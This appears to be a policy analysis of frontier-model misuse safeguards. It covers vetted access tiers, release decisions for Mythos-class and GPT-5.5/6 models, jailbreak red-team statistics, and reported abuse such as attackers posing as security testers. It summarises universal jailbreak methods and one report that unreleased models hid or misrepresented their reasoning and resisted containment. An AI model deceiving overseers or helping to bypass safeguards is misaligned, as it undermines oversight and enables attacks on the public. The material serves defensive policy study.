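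OpenAI has a similar programme called Daybreak. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reports that in August 2026 the company split the programme into Blue and Red tiers and introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber, which complies more readily with authorised research into software flaws. A successor, GPT-6 Cyber, followed on 5 November. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes it as a version of GPT-6 Astra trained to find flaws and develop fixes while staying within the limits a researcher sets.

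The checks apply to organisations first and then to the people in them. TrustList's *GPT-6-Cyber* explains that an organisation needs access to Daybreak Red, the highest tier, and then a separate approval for this model. Its staff must sign in through the organisation's own login system and confirm their identity a second way, such as with a phone code. These steps make a stolen password less useful and let the organisation cut off someone who leaves. They do little against an employee who misuses the model or an intruder who has taken over an employee's computer.

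Vetting customers helped make the release of GPT-6 Cyber acceptable to OpenAI. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that the model wrote working attacks for 948 known Linux flaws, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The model also found 81 new Firefox flaws that Mozilla rated high severity. OpenAI gave the model its highest risk rating for cybersecurity but still released it to selected customers, and it plans to include everyone in Daybreak Red. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, attributes the small initial group to concern that the model could greatly strengthen cyberattacks if the wrong people had it.

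So vetting also has a licensing effect, but it may do much less harm than the one from refusals. Suppose the bare model could cause 100 units of harm a year, attackers could do half of that with a substitute, defenders could prevent 10 units with the model, and the developer would otherwise withhold it. The two ways of releasing it, and a looser form of vetting, might then compare like this:

| Release | Misuse stopped | Defensive work lost | Harm added | Harm defenders prevent | Net change |
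|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public, with safeguards | 70% | 20% | 15 | 8 | +7 |
| Vetted users only | 99% | 50% | 0.5 | 5 | −4.5 |
| Many more vetted users | 90% | 30% | 5 | 7 | −2 |

These figures are invented, but they show why vetting can do good even though it excludes half of the useful work. In the last row, a longer list of users reaches more defenders but lets in enough attackers to reduce the overall benefit. The comparison is less favourable in biology, where defenders gain less from quick access.

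Restricted access can also be a step toward public release. In June 2026, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to approved customers at the US administration's request (ABC News, *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*, 2026), then released it generally in July. A developer can use such a period to find unexpected misuse and repair its safeguards, which Casper and colleagues recommend doing before publishing weights. But the publicly released model still depends on those safeguards.

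The strongest models offered only to vetted users also have public counterparts. Mythos 5's is Fable 5, and GPT-6 Cyber's is GPT-6 Astra. Anyone who breaks the safeguards on the public version gets at least some of the abilities that vetting was meant to restrict. Vetting can therefore replace refusals only if the public version lacks those abilities.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could filter dangerous knowledge out of its model and keep it in a separate database that only trusted users can connect to. The filtered model could still use text that someone gives it, which is a weakness in an open-weight model but here would let trusted users work with the database. A jailbreak of the public service would reveal little, because neither the model nor the service would contain the dangerous knowledge. This should work better for biological knowledge than for hacking, which Kimi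 K3.1 Pro could still do after Moonshot removed the security material.

### Putting the defences where attacks land

Making the model itself safe may also be the wrong goal when the model cannot detect its user's intent. *AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 essay co-written by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, illustrates this with phishing, in which a criminal sends emails that trick people into opening a harmful link. The email can look like any other urgent message from a colleague. The harmful part is the web page behind the link, and because the model has no access to that page, it could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only if it refused to write any emails at all.

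The essay makes a similar argument about biological weapons. Most of an attacker's questions would concern ordinary laboratory work, so a model would have to refuse all bioengineering requests to be certain never to help. The essay concludes that defences against misuse should mainly be outside the model, where attackers try to use its output. For phishing, the defences are email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses. Özcan and colleagues add stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA and stronger cybersecurity standards for power grids and other essential services.

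Such defences work against the misuse of any model, including stolen models and open-weight models without refusals. If they halve the harm that attackers can do, they also halve the harm from a mistaken release. They do not depend on the developer's judgment, though a developer could still exaggerate how well they work to justify a release.

The essay still supports refusals for material that is harmful in itself, such as sexual images of children, and regards monitoring as a real advantage of closed models. An investigator who can review hundreds of requests from one account has much more evidence of intent than a classifier that must judge a single request. The essay also supports continued red-teaming, but to warn society about new kinds of attack, since it assumes that people can misuse any model.

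Its case was stronger for the models of 2024, when the paper concluded that open-weight models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws. By late 2026, a single model could write working attacks for hundreds of flaws in Linux, and the people who repair software were already struggling to keep up. Outside defences can take months or years to build, and the public pays much of the cost. A developer that relies on these defences therefore has a reason to delay a dangerous release until they are in place, especially if it plans to publish the weights, which it could not take back.

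## Whether developers would have withheld the models: the release record

A safeguard has a licensing effect only if the developer might have withheld the model without it. Nobody can observe what a company would have done, so the best available evidence is how developers explained keeping finished models from the public after announcing them, and what ended each delay. The most complete case is from spring 2026, when Anthropic declined to release a Mythos-class model, repeated its reason twice, and then released one nine weeks after first declining.

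### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

Before Anthropic let its staff use Mythos Preview widely in February, it spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage the company's own systems, a step it had never taken before. Further tests showed that the model was much better at hacking than Claude Opus 4.6, which had turned known flaws in Firefox into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks in the same experiment.

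On 7 April, Anthropic announced that only its partners in Project Glasswing would get Claude Mythos Preview. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, quotes its two reasons. Software makers needed time to fix flaws in their products before similar models spread, and a general release would require new safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs. Anthropic did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but it hoped to release later models of the same class after trying the new safeguards on a weaker model. Willison remarked that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to generate publicity, but he thought the caution was justified in this case.

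No rule required Anthropic to withhold the model. In a footnote to the system card, where it reports its tests of the model, Anthropic wrote that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". This is good evidence that the company would give up sales voluntarily. It also meant that Anthropic could reverse the decision without meeting any published standard.

The following week, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 with safeguards that blocked high-risk cybersecurity requests. During training, the company had also experimented with ways to reduce the model's hacking ability. It expected that seeing how the safeguards worked in real use would help it work towards a broad release of Mythos-class models.

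On 22 May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models, and gave this as the reason Anthropic had not released one. Anthropic said it would first need "far stronger safeguards", which it expected to have in the near future. On 2 June, it wrote that it and, to its knowledge, all other developers "have yet to develop" the safeguards a general release would need. Seven days later, on 9 June, it released Fable 5 and described the model's safeguards as "robust enough for a general release".

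By then, software makers had made little progress on the repairs that had been the other reason for waiting. Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. By 22 May, it had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they could not keep up. The count of 75 probably missed some repairs, and most of the usual 90-day repair period remained. Still, a company waiting mainly for repairs would have waited longer. Anthropic released Fable 5 because it trusted the classifiers to keep attackers from using the model on flaws that remained open.

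### Why Anthropic changed its answer

The simplest explanation is that the safeguards improved. In Anthropic's test, an automated attacker succeeded 73% of the time against Opus 4.7 and about 5% of the time against Fable 5. Anthropic had also tested new safeguards on weaker models before applying them to a stronger one, as it had said in April it would. Part of the improvement came from the wide safety margin, but a wide margin still makes attacks harder.

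However, Anthropic cannot have built these safeguards in the week after 2 June. By 5 June, outside testers had made about 100,000 attempts to break nearly the same safeguards on Opus 4.8. One testing company, Trajectory Labs, spent five days adapting an earlier attack to the version that Anthropic launched, so that version existed by about 4 June. On 2 June, "yet to develop" therefore probably meant that the safeguards were unfinished or that Anthropic had not tested them enough to rely on them. The biggest change in the final week was in the company's confidence in them.

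Anthropic may also have lowered its requirements. On 2 June, it said the challenge was to make safeguards both strong and precise. A week later, it released safeguards that were strong but imprecise, and said its priority had been to release Fable 5 safely as soon as it could, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". That compromise mainly hurt honest users, because a company can accept more false alarms without letting through more attackers.

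It is harder to tell whether Anthropic also lowered the strength it required of its safeguards, because it never published a measurable standard. In June, it said it had made the release conditional on safeguards that could "reliably prevent misuse". AISI was still testing the classifiers when Fable 5 went on sale, and Anthropic predicted in its system card that they would withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. That might count as reliable prevention to someone who expects attackers to give up quickly, but not to someone worried about a well-funded group that could keep trying for months.

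Anthropic's formal risk categories also don't show what it would have done with weaker classifiers. Under its Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document written to meet regulatory requirements, the company placed the model in the lower of two tiers of cyber risk. Models in this tier can help with attacks that use known methods but still depend on people for large operations. Anthropic voluntarily added the stronger safeguards because the model had done so well in its tests. As with its decision to withhold Mythos Preview, the company went beyond its written rules on the judgment of its staff.

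The third explanation is commercial. The release came just over a week after Anthropic confidentially filed to sell shares to the public (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). Fable 5 cost twice as much as Opus 4.8, and investors would presumably have liked to see Anthropic's best model on general sale. Dianne Na Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Nolan that the timing was "very much due to us feeling more confident with our safety guardrails". Nolan reports no evidence that the filing influenced the decision, though the timing is suggestive. Anthropic had also forgone general sales of a Mythos-class model for two months, which it would have been less likely to do if revenue had been its only concern.

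A shortage of computing power could explain the delay better than the share sale does. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* raised the possibility that Anthropic was rolling Mythos out slowly because it lacked the hardware to serve more people. Some details of the June launch fit this. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 cost less than half as much as Mythos Preview, which suggests that they were cheaper to run. But Anthropic still planned to remove Fable 5 from its subscription plans after two weeks and restore it only when it had enough capacity. If Anthropic could not have served Mythos Preview to the public in April, it would have withheld the model then regardless of its safeguards, and the delay would be weaker evidence of how the company treats danger.

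The evidence is clearer that Anthropic's wish to launch quickly affected the design of its safeguards. At launch, Anthropic had Fable 5 give weaker help to people who seemed to be building rival frontier models, without telling them. Users objected, and Anthropic made the limits visible within 48 hours. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes the company's explanation that visible safeguards take longer to get right because users can probe them, whereas hidden ones had allowed it to "ship quickly". Anthropic called this "the wrong tradeoff".

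Both explanations can be true. The classifiers had improved a great deal, and Anthropic accepted broad blocks and a hidden safeguard to launch sooner. But the explanations imply different values of p0, the chance of release without the safeguard. If Anthropic was waiting for the classifiers to meet a fixed standard, it would have kept withholding the model without them, and p0 was close to zero that summer. If the standard could move, Anthropic might also have accepted somewhat weaker classifiers in June, and p0 was higher. In that case the safeguard still helped bring about the release, but its quality mattered less than having one at all.

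### The older model as the alternative

Mowshowitz made the bluntest case for a low p0. When users complained that Fable 5's classifiers kept sending their questions to Opus 4.8, Mowshowitz replied, "The alternative to Fable was never Mythos. The alternative is Opus." Mowshowitz argued that without the classifiers, users would have had Opus 4.8 all the time, because Anthropic would not have given them an unprotected Mythos-class model.

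If Mowshowitz is right, the public gained a better model because of the safeguards, and so did any attacker who could break them. The extra danger is the difference between that model and the one they would otherwise have had. In Anthropic's test based on flaws in Firefox, Mythos 5, the model underneath Fable 5, produced a working attack in 88.4% of 250 attempts, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. The test left out some of the browser's normal defences, so the figures overstate what either model could do to a real user. But they show that a person who breaks Fable 5's safeguards gets much more help with this kind of attack than the older Opus 4.8 could have given.

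Mowshowitz was answering frustrated customers, not reporting on Anthropic's deliberations. The company also had an option between giving everyone Opus and giving everyone Fable. As of 2 June, it planned to expand Project Glasswing further and to give many more organisations Mythos-class abilities through its programme for verified security professionals. If the classifiers had failed their tests, Anthropic would most likely have added more vetted users that summer and kept the public on Opus 4.8.

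That alternative fits the critics' argument well. Vetted defenders would have had the abilities they needed most, and the public release would have added access for attackers along with benefits for everyone else. Those benefits were considerable. Few sessions triggered the classifiers, so most of the release's value lay outside cybersecurity and biology, in work such as programming and finance, and weighing only attacks against defence leaves that value out.

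### GPT-5.5

OpenAI released a model of similar ability, GPT-5.5, to the public on 23 April 2026, 16 days after Anthropic announced that it was withholding Mythos Preview. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time on AISI's expert-level hacking tasks and Mythos Preview 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error. It concludes that Anthropic's extra caution may have been unnecessary.

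Later results favoured Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes tests of a newer version of the model on two simulated networks. Anthropic also compared the two companies' models at exploiting 41 flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs code from web pages. It divided each attack into 16 steps and counted how many each model completed.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
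|---|---|---|
| AISI's expert-level tasks, average success | 71.4% | 68.6% |
| Complete attacks on a simulated company network | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Complete attacks on a simulated industrial control system | None | 3 of 10 |
| Steps achieved in exploiting V8 flaws | 34% | 69% |

GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview were about equal on short, self-contained tasks, but Mythos Preview was better at long attacks and at turning flaws into working exploits. The result on exploits comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in showing that its model was exceptional, but OpenAI's findings are consistent with it. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 could investigate well-protected software for days and find promising flaws, but never produced a complete working attack on that software by itself.

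This was central to OpenAI's decision. The company rated GPT-5.5 High in cybersecurity but below Critical, the level that Astra later reached. It expanded its safeguards and reserved the riskiest work for vetted defenders, and its Safety Advisory Group found that the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk. Anthropic had reported that Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers on its own. OpenAI's staff might have rated such a model Critical, so differences between the models, as well as in the companies' caution, may help explain why the two companies decided differently.

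The companies also seem to have held their safeguards to different standards. On 22 May, a month after OpenAI released GPT-5.5, Anthropic wrote that no company had adequate safeguards for a Mythos-class model. Either Anthropic did not count GPT-5.5 as a model of that class, or it thought OpenAI's safeguards were inadequate. OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 even though AISI found a universal jailbreak before the launch and could not verify the final repairs. This suggests that p1, the chance of release with a safeguard, is high even when an outside tester has reason to doubt the safeguard. It doesn't show what OpenAI would have done without safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework would have forbidden the release in that case, but the company has never published a case in which the framework alone permanently kept a finished model from the public.

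The release of GPT-5.5 also bears on the claim that one company's release forces its rivals to follow. Anthropic waited another 47 days before releasing a Mythos-class model, and it cited its safeguards throughout. Pressure from OpenAI may have contributed to the June decision, but it did not force an immediate release. Anthropic's delay prevented less harm once GPT-5.5 was available, because an attacker who could jailbreak GPT-5.5 could use it instead of a Mythos-class model for much ordinary hacking. The delay still prevented more harm from attacks on browsers, where GPT-5.5 was much weaker.

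### Earlier and later cases

Developers had held models back before 2026. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote convincing paragraphs, but the company published only a much smaller version. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, OpenAI feared that people would use the full model for disinformation and spam. It published larger versions in stages and the full model in November, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. By then, other researchers had built similar models. In *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz calls GPT-2 harmless in hindsight but considers the concern reasonable at the time, since OpenAI did not know what it had.

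OpenAI ended that delay and released GPT-2 because it had come to think the danger was small, not because of any licensing effect from a safeguard. It published the model's weights, so it could not have controlled how people used them.

In March 2024, OpenAI described Voice Engine, a model that could imitate a person's voice from a 15-second recording. It gave only a small group of partners access, citing the risk of impersonation, particularly in an election year. A year later, it had not made voice cloning generally available. But OpenAI was already using the same technology for the preset voices in ChatGPT, so it could earn money from the model without letting customers copy any voice they chose. Withholding is much easier when a company can separate the dangerous ability from the product. Anthropic did something similar when it launched Fable 5 with most biology blocked.

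Claude Opus 4 shows that a safeguard can affect a release without visibly delaying it. When Anthropic launched the model in May 2025, it could not rule out that the model would give meaningful help with biological or chemical weapons, so it activated its ASL-3 protections the same day. Its policy at the time required these protections before general release. Without them, Anthropic would have had to delay the model or break its own rule. Opus 4 is therefore better evidence of a low p0 than its release date suggests, because Anthropic had promised in writing, before it made the release decision, to wait until the protections were ready.

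OpenAI's delays of GPT-5.6 Sol, at the US administration's request, and of GPT-6 Astra, while it strengthened its protections, came later in 2026.

The most recent delay involves models that Anthropic and OpenAI have not announced. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on interviews with more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at the two companies. They said both companies had models far stronger than their public ones and had struggled to make them safe enough to release. Staff were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and some thought training should stop. OpenAI told Mills it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so harmed its own interests.

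The people Mills spoke to were mainly worried about controlling the models. They said the strongest ones had been hard to contain in internal tests and had sometimes hidden their reasoning or given misleading accounts of it. A classifier that blocks customers' requests for malware does not solve that problem, so better misuse safeguards alone would not lead companies to release these models. Some staff also feared that executives would put profit before safety, in which case the companies could release the models before anyone has solved the control problem.

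A company can also benefit from a model it does not release. Mills writes that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. As models become more useful for research, a company gives up less by keeping one internal than it did when it could profit only by selling access. This could make companies more willing to withhold models, although the models could still do harm inside the company.

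| Model | Stated reason for holding it back | Length of the delay | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | Disinformation and spam | About nine months for the full version | Release in stages, with no strong evidence of misuse |
| Voice Engine (2024) | Impersonation | At least a year for voice cloning | No general release in the first year |
| Claude Opus 4 (2025) | Not held back | None | Safeguards were ready at launch |
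| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | Weak safeguards and unrepaired software | 63 days until the release of Fable 5 | New classifiers on a newer model |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | Not held back | None | OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient at launch |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) | Request from the US administration | From June to July | General release |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | Possible Critical cyber ability | Less than four weeks after the first warning | Stronger safeguards |
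| Unannounced models (2026) | Difficulty of controlling them | Still continuing in late November | Nothing so far |

Mythos Preview and Astra come closest to the situation critics describe. In each case, the company said the model was too dangerous to release as it stood, worked on its safeguards, and released that model or a similar one within about two months. Both companies cited safeguards as the reason the delay ended. These are only two cases, from two companies, in one year.

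### Stated reasons and actual choices

A company's explanation is weak evidence of what it would have done otherwise. Anthropic and OpenAI benefit if the public believes they would hold back a dangerous model. They also benefit if customers believe a model is powerful enough to be dangerous, which was Willison's point about publicity. A company short of computing power would rather attribute withholding a model to its high standards than to its lack of hardware. None of this shows that Anthropic's explanation was false. Its actions over nine weeks were consistent with that explanation, but they would also be consistent with a company that cared about safety and had too little hardware.

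The length of a delay is a poor measure of the licensing effect. If a developer finishes its safeguards before the model is ready, as Anthropic did with Opus 4, there is no delay, even if the developer would have waited a year without them. Every model also goes through ordinary testing, so a company isn't necessarily withholding a model it hasn't released. And a company might abandon a dangerous model without telling anyone. Such decisions would be the best evidence of a low p0, but the public record leaves them out.

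If a developer voluntarily withdrew a model after its safeguards failed, that would be stronger evidence that it would not have released the model without them. The suspension of Fable 5 three days after its launch is weaker evidence of Anthropic's willingness to withhold a model, because it followed a government order.

The largest gap in the evidence is how long Anthropic would have waited if its classifiers had continued to fail. It might have held out until rivals had Mythos-class models, or it might have released the model in July with weaker protection. In the earlier example, where a bare release causes 100 units of harm a year, the harm added by an early release depends on how long the company would otherwise have waited for a better safeguard:

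| Wait avoided by releasing early | Added harm if the safeguard stops 70% of misuse | Added harm if it stops 95% |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 1.25 | 0.2 |
| Six months | 7.5 | 1.25 |

In this example, a weak safeguard that brings a release forward by one month adds as much harm as a strong one that brings it forward by six. Anthropic's statements support a wait of at least some weeks, but don't establish whether it would be one month or six.

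## How much misuse the safeguards stop: tests and reported abuse

Nobody has directly measured what share of misuse safeguards stop. The evidence comes from red-teaming and from reports about people whom developers caught misusing their models.

### How long an expert needs

UK AISI has looked for universal jailbreaks in the models of most leading developers and has found one in every system it tested, but the time this takes has changed a great deal. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, compares tests of two leading models that came out six months apart. In both tests, an expert tried to get answers to questions about biological misuse. The expert needed 10 minutes with the older model, because a publicly known jailbreak still worked on it. The newer model took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and the expert had to develop a new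 jailbreak. The two jailbreaks worked about equally well.

The 40-fold rise applies to one of the best-defended subjects on one of the best-defended models. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about this work at AISI, gave rough times for other comparisons:

| Comparison | Weaker protection | Stronger protection |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
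| One model, other harmful requests against biological misuse | 10 minutes | About 5 hours |
| Recent models from different developers | 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

A company that protects biology well may therefore leave other subjects almost unprotected. Greater general ability does not solve this by itself. In a public competition that UK AISI ran with the security company Gray Swan, differences in general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models withstood attacks. AISI attributes strong safeguards mainly to the effort and money a developer puts into them. Davies added that testers had responded to each improvement in defences with more sophisticated attacks.

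### Tests before the 2026 launches

The models that developers released in 2026 could do more damage, so their safeguards had more to prevent. Before OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April, it gave AISI a set of malicious cyber requests. In six hours of expert work, AISI found a universal jailbreak that worked on all of them, including in tasks where the model takes many steps with software tools. OpenAI changed the safeguards several times in response, but a configuration problem in the version it supplied kept AISI from checking whether the final safeguards worked. Other outside testers had also found jailbreaks, and the launch version blocked all the serious ones that OpenAI had verified. This shows that OpenAI could repair known weaknesses, but not how long a new one would take to find.

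OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 much more heavily, using over 700,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. Four private red-teaming organisations also worked on the models for more than a month. The best jailbreak from the automated search at first succeeded on 10% of the tasks in a hacking test, but on none after repairs.

AISI still found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round. They often took only hours to develop, and some worked for long tasks such as finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix each one, but AISI expected that further testing would reveal similar jailbreaks.

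AISI's testers had help a criminal would not get. They could read the reasoning of the AI system that monitors conversations, the exact wording of the policy it applies, and the labels the classifiers gave each message. An outsider sees only whether an answer arrives and, if none does, has to guess which layer blocked it. In earlier tests of its biology safeguards, OpenAI had also given AISI versions of its models with some protections removed, and turned off certain safeguards and account enforcement so the testers could examine one part of the system at a time.

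Claude Fable 5 did better in tests before its June launch. A bug bounty, in which Anthropic paid outsiders for successful attacks, produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. The professional red-teaming organisations Anthropic worked with had not found one for long tasks either, though AISI made progress towards one in a brief first round of testing. Another partner sent the model single harmful requests about planning attacks, writing exploits and avoiding detection. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 complied with none of them, even when the partner tried each of 30 public jailbreak techniques.

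The 1,000 hours are not directly comparable with AISI's six hours on GPT-5.5, because they combine the time of many people, some of whom may have tried the same ideas, while the six hours are how long one expert team took to succeed. The bounty also did not rule out a narrower weakness. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, the US government restricted access to Fable 5 within three days of the launch over a cybersecurity jailbreak that Amazon had reported.

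### The same attacks on four companies' models

These tests used different attackers, requests and access, so they cannot be used to rank the companies. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) ran the same test on four leading models at FAR.AI in July. They wrote 360 dangerous requests, divided equally among five areas: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear threats, explosives, and cyberattacks. They then built 1,500 jailbreaks by combining techniques mostly adapted from public sources. A program assembled 1,000 at random, and an experienced red-teamer assembled the other 500. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one area.

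| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

The expert had not tuned the combinations to any particular model, but more than three quarters of them were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, made by SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). For Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), estimates that an attacker using this method would have to spend at least $14,000, which is a statistical lower bound. If a random search of 1,000 combinations finds no jailbreaks, as many as three or four in every 1,000 could still work.

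The method also makes attacks less likely to succeed. The researchers fixed every attack in advance, without adapting it to the model's answers, and tested only ordinary chat, not long tasks with tools. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks because of their cost, though they note that such attacks work particularly well against the most robust models. A week before FAR.AI tested GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had published AISI's finding that testers with privileged access could jailbreak the same model family within hours. The two results are compatible, since someone who copies known techniques will probably fail against GPT-5.6 Sol, while an expert team that can study its defences will probably succeed.

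Timm and colleagues warn that a terrorist whom one model turns away could look for another that helps. In the earlier calculation, this raises m, the fraction of the harm that attackers can do with a substitute, provided that the less protected model is capable enough for the attack. It does not lower s, the share of misuse that Fable 5's safeguards stop. Open-weight models with their safeguards removed have the same effect.

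### The models of autumn 2026

A newer model is not always harder to break. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence tested three Claude models through the ordinary commercial service. An uncensored AI model, with no human expert involved, wrote attacks to get the models to answer 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, from hate speech to malware. Franco counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five AI judges from different companies found the answer harmful.

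The two kinds of attack tried on all three models succeeded in 2.7% of attempts against Fable 5, 5.8% against the older Opus 4.8, and 8.2% against Fable 5.1, released in September. Franco used a different attacking model for Fable 5.1, so the comparison is not quite fair to it. Anthropic's strongest classifiers also don't cover most of the ten categories tested. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded most often with requests involving psychological manipulation and white-collar crime. For exploit development and ransomware, the misuse most relevant to the decision to release a Mythos-class model, success rates against both Fable models were close to zero.

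Franco's results also suggest how much FAR.AI's test may have missed. Fixed disguises worked against Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 in fewer than 0.2% of about 47,000 attempts on each model. The most successful attack that adjusted to the model's replies worked on 8.5% of requests to Opus 4.8 and 5.0% of those to Fable 5. Fable 5 did better against that attack mostly because it more often gave no reply. When the models did reply, the attack succeeded roughly 10% of the time against both.

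OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's system card also shows a rise from 10.3% to 98.2% in tests on severe biological misuse. OpenAI presents the cyber figures as progress in the model's own refusals, which are only one layer of its safeguards. It also trained Astra to refuse a broader range of risky requests from accounts it considers high-risk.

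In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol resisted only about a tenth of the severe biology jailbreaks, yet FAR.AI could not find a universal biology jailbreak in the product customers use. The two sets of attacks differed, but the most likely explanation is that the classifiers stopped much of what the refusal training let through. If so, Sol had one strong layer of protection and Astra's better refusals add a second, though the same attacks may defeat both.

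### From test results to a share of misuse

A red-team result measures how hard a safeguard is to break. The share of misuse the safeguard stops also depends on who is trying, how long they persist and what they do with the answers. Suppose 1,000 people want dangerous help from a model, and they need ten times as long as AISI's experts to break its safeguard. 900 of them would give up within an hour, another 90 within 20 hours, and 10 would never give up.

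These people would need 100 minutes to break the safeguards of the older model in AISI's comparison, so 100 of them would succeed. The newer model would take them 70 hours, and only 10 would succeed. In this example, a 40-fold rise in effort cuts the number of successful attackers tenfold. The number would fall much less if most attackers either gave up within 100 minutes or kept trying for more than 70 hours, because those attackers would get the same result against both models.

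Real attackers differ from testers in ways that make tests both overstate and understate how much misuse the safeguards stop. Few attackers have the skill of AISI's team, which expects a novice to need far longer to develop a similar jailbreak. Tests also tend to leave out account bans, which may stop an attacker before they finish the six hours of work it took to jailbreak GPT-5.5.

However, attackers can keep trying after a testing contract would have ended, or wait for someone else to find a jailbreak. In the example above, if one of the 10 persistent people publishes a technique that anyone can copy in a few minutes, the safeguard stops almost none of the 1,000 until the developer repairs it. The time a jailbreak stays usable after someone shares it then matters much more than the average time it takes to find one.

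A jailbreak can succeed without causing harm, because the attacker still has to obtain materials, carry out laboratory work or get past a victim's defences. UK AISI cautions that its tests do not measure whether the information a model gives is accurate or whether a novice could use it. Researchers had also hoped that jailbreaks would make a model's answers worse, since a heavily disguised request is harder to answer well. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this at Anthropic in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* by running 28 jailbreaks on five benchmarks. The small model Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its performance, while Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model they tested, lost 7.7% when it could think for as long as possible.

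The most effective jailbreak that Zhu and colleagues tried against classifiers barely reduced the model's performance. OpenAI found the same with its best automated jailbreak for GPT-5.6. With blocking turned off, the model completed 83.0% of the hacking test with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. For strong models, a universal jailbreak therefore gives attackers nearly all the capability they would have if the model had no safeguards. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to count on jailbreaks weakening a model when arguing that a release is safe.

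Anthropic and its partners have drafted a scale that rates cyber jailbreaks from CJS-0 to CJS-4, which would make test results better reflect harm. According to IT Brief New Zealand, the rating depends partly on how much capability the attacker gains and over how broad a range of tasks. To estimate s, a developer would still need to know how many attackers have the jailbreak.

### What happened in cases of real abuse

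Reports of actual misuse include bans, mistakes and real victims, which tests leave out. In the best-known case, Anthropic detected suspicious activity in Claude Code, its programming tool, in September 2025. In November it disclosed that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used the tool to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group had presented the attacks to Claude as legitimate security testing. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in only for a few important decisions.

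The attackers broke into a small number of their targets. Anthropic investigated for ten days, banned accounts as it found them and notified the affected organisations. Refusal training had therefore failed, and monitoring caught the attackers only after some of the break-ins. But monitoring did end their use of those accounts, which might otherwise have continued for months.

Some organisations escaped for reasons other than the safeguards. Many attacks fail because the victim's own defences hold. Claude also made mistakes during the campaign. It sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, or presented public information as secret. These errors also protected some of the targets, but later models probably make fewer of them.

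In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a cybercriminal had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal threatened to publish the data and sometimes demanded more than $500,000. After these thefts, Anthropic banned the accounts and developed a classifier to detect similar activity, which may have prevented more of them.

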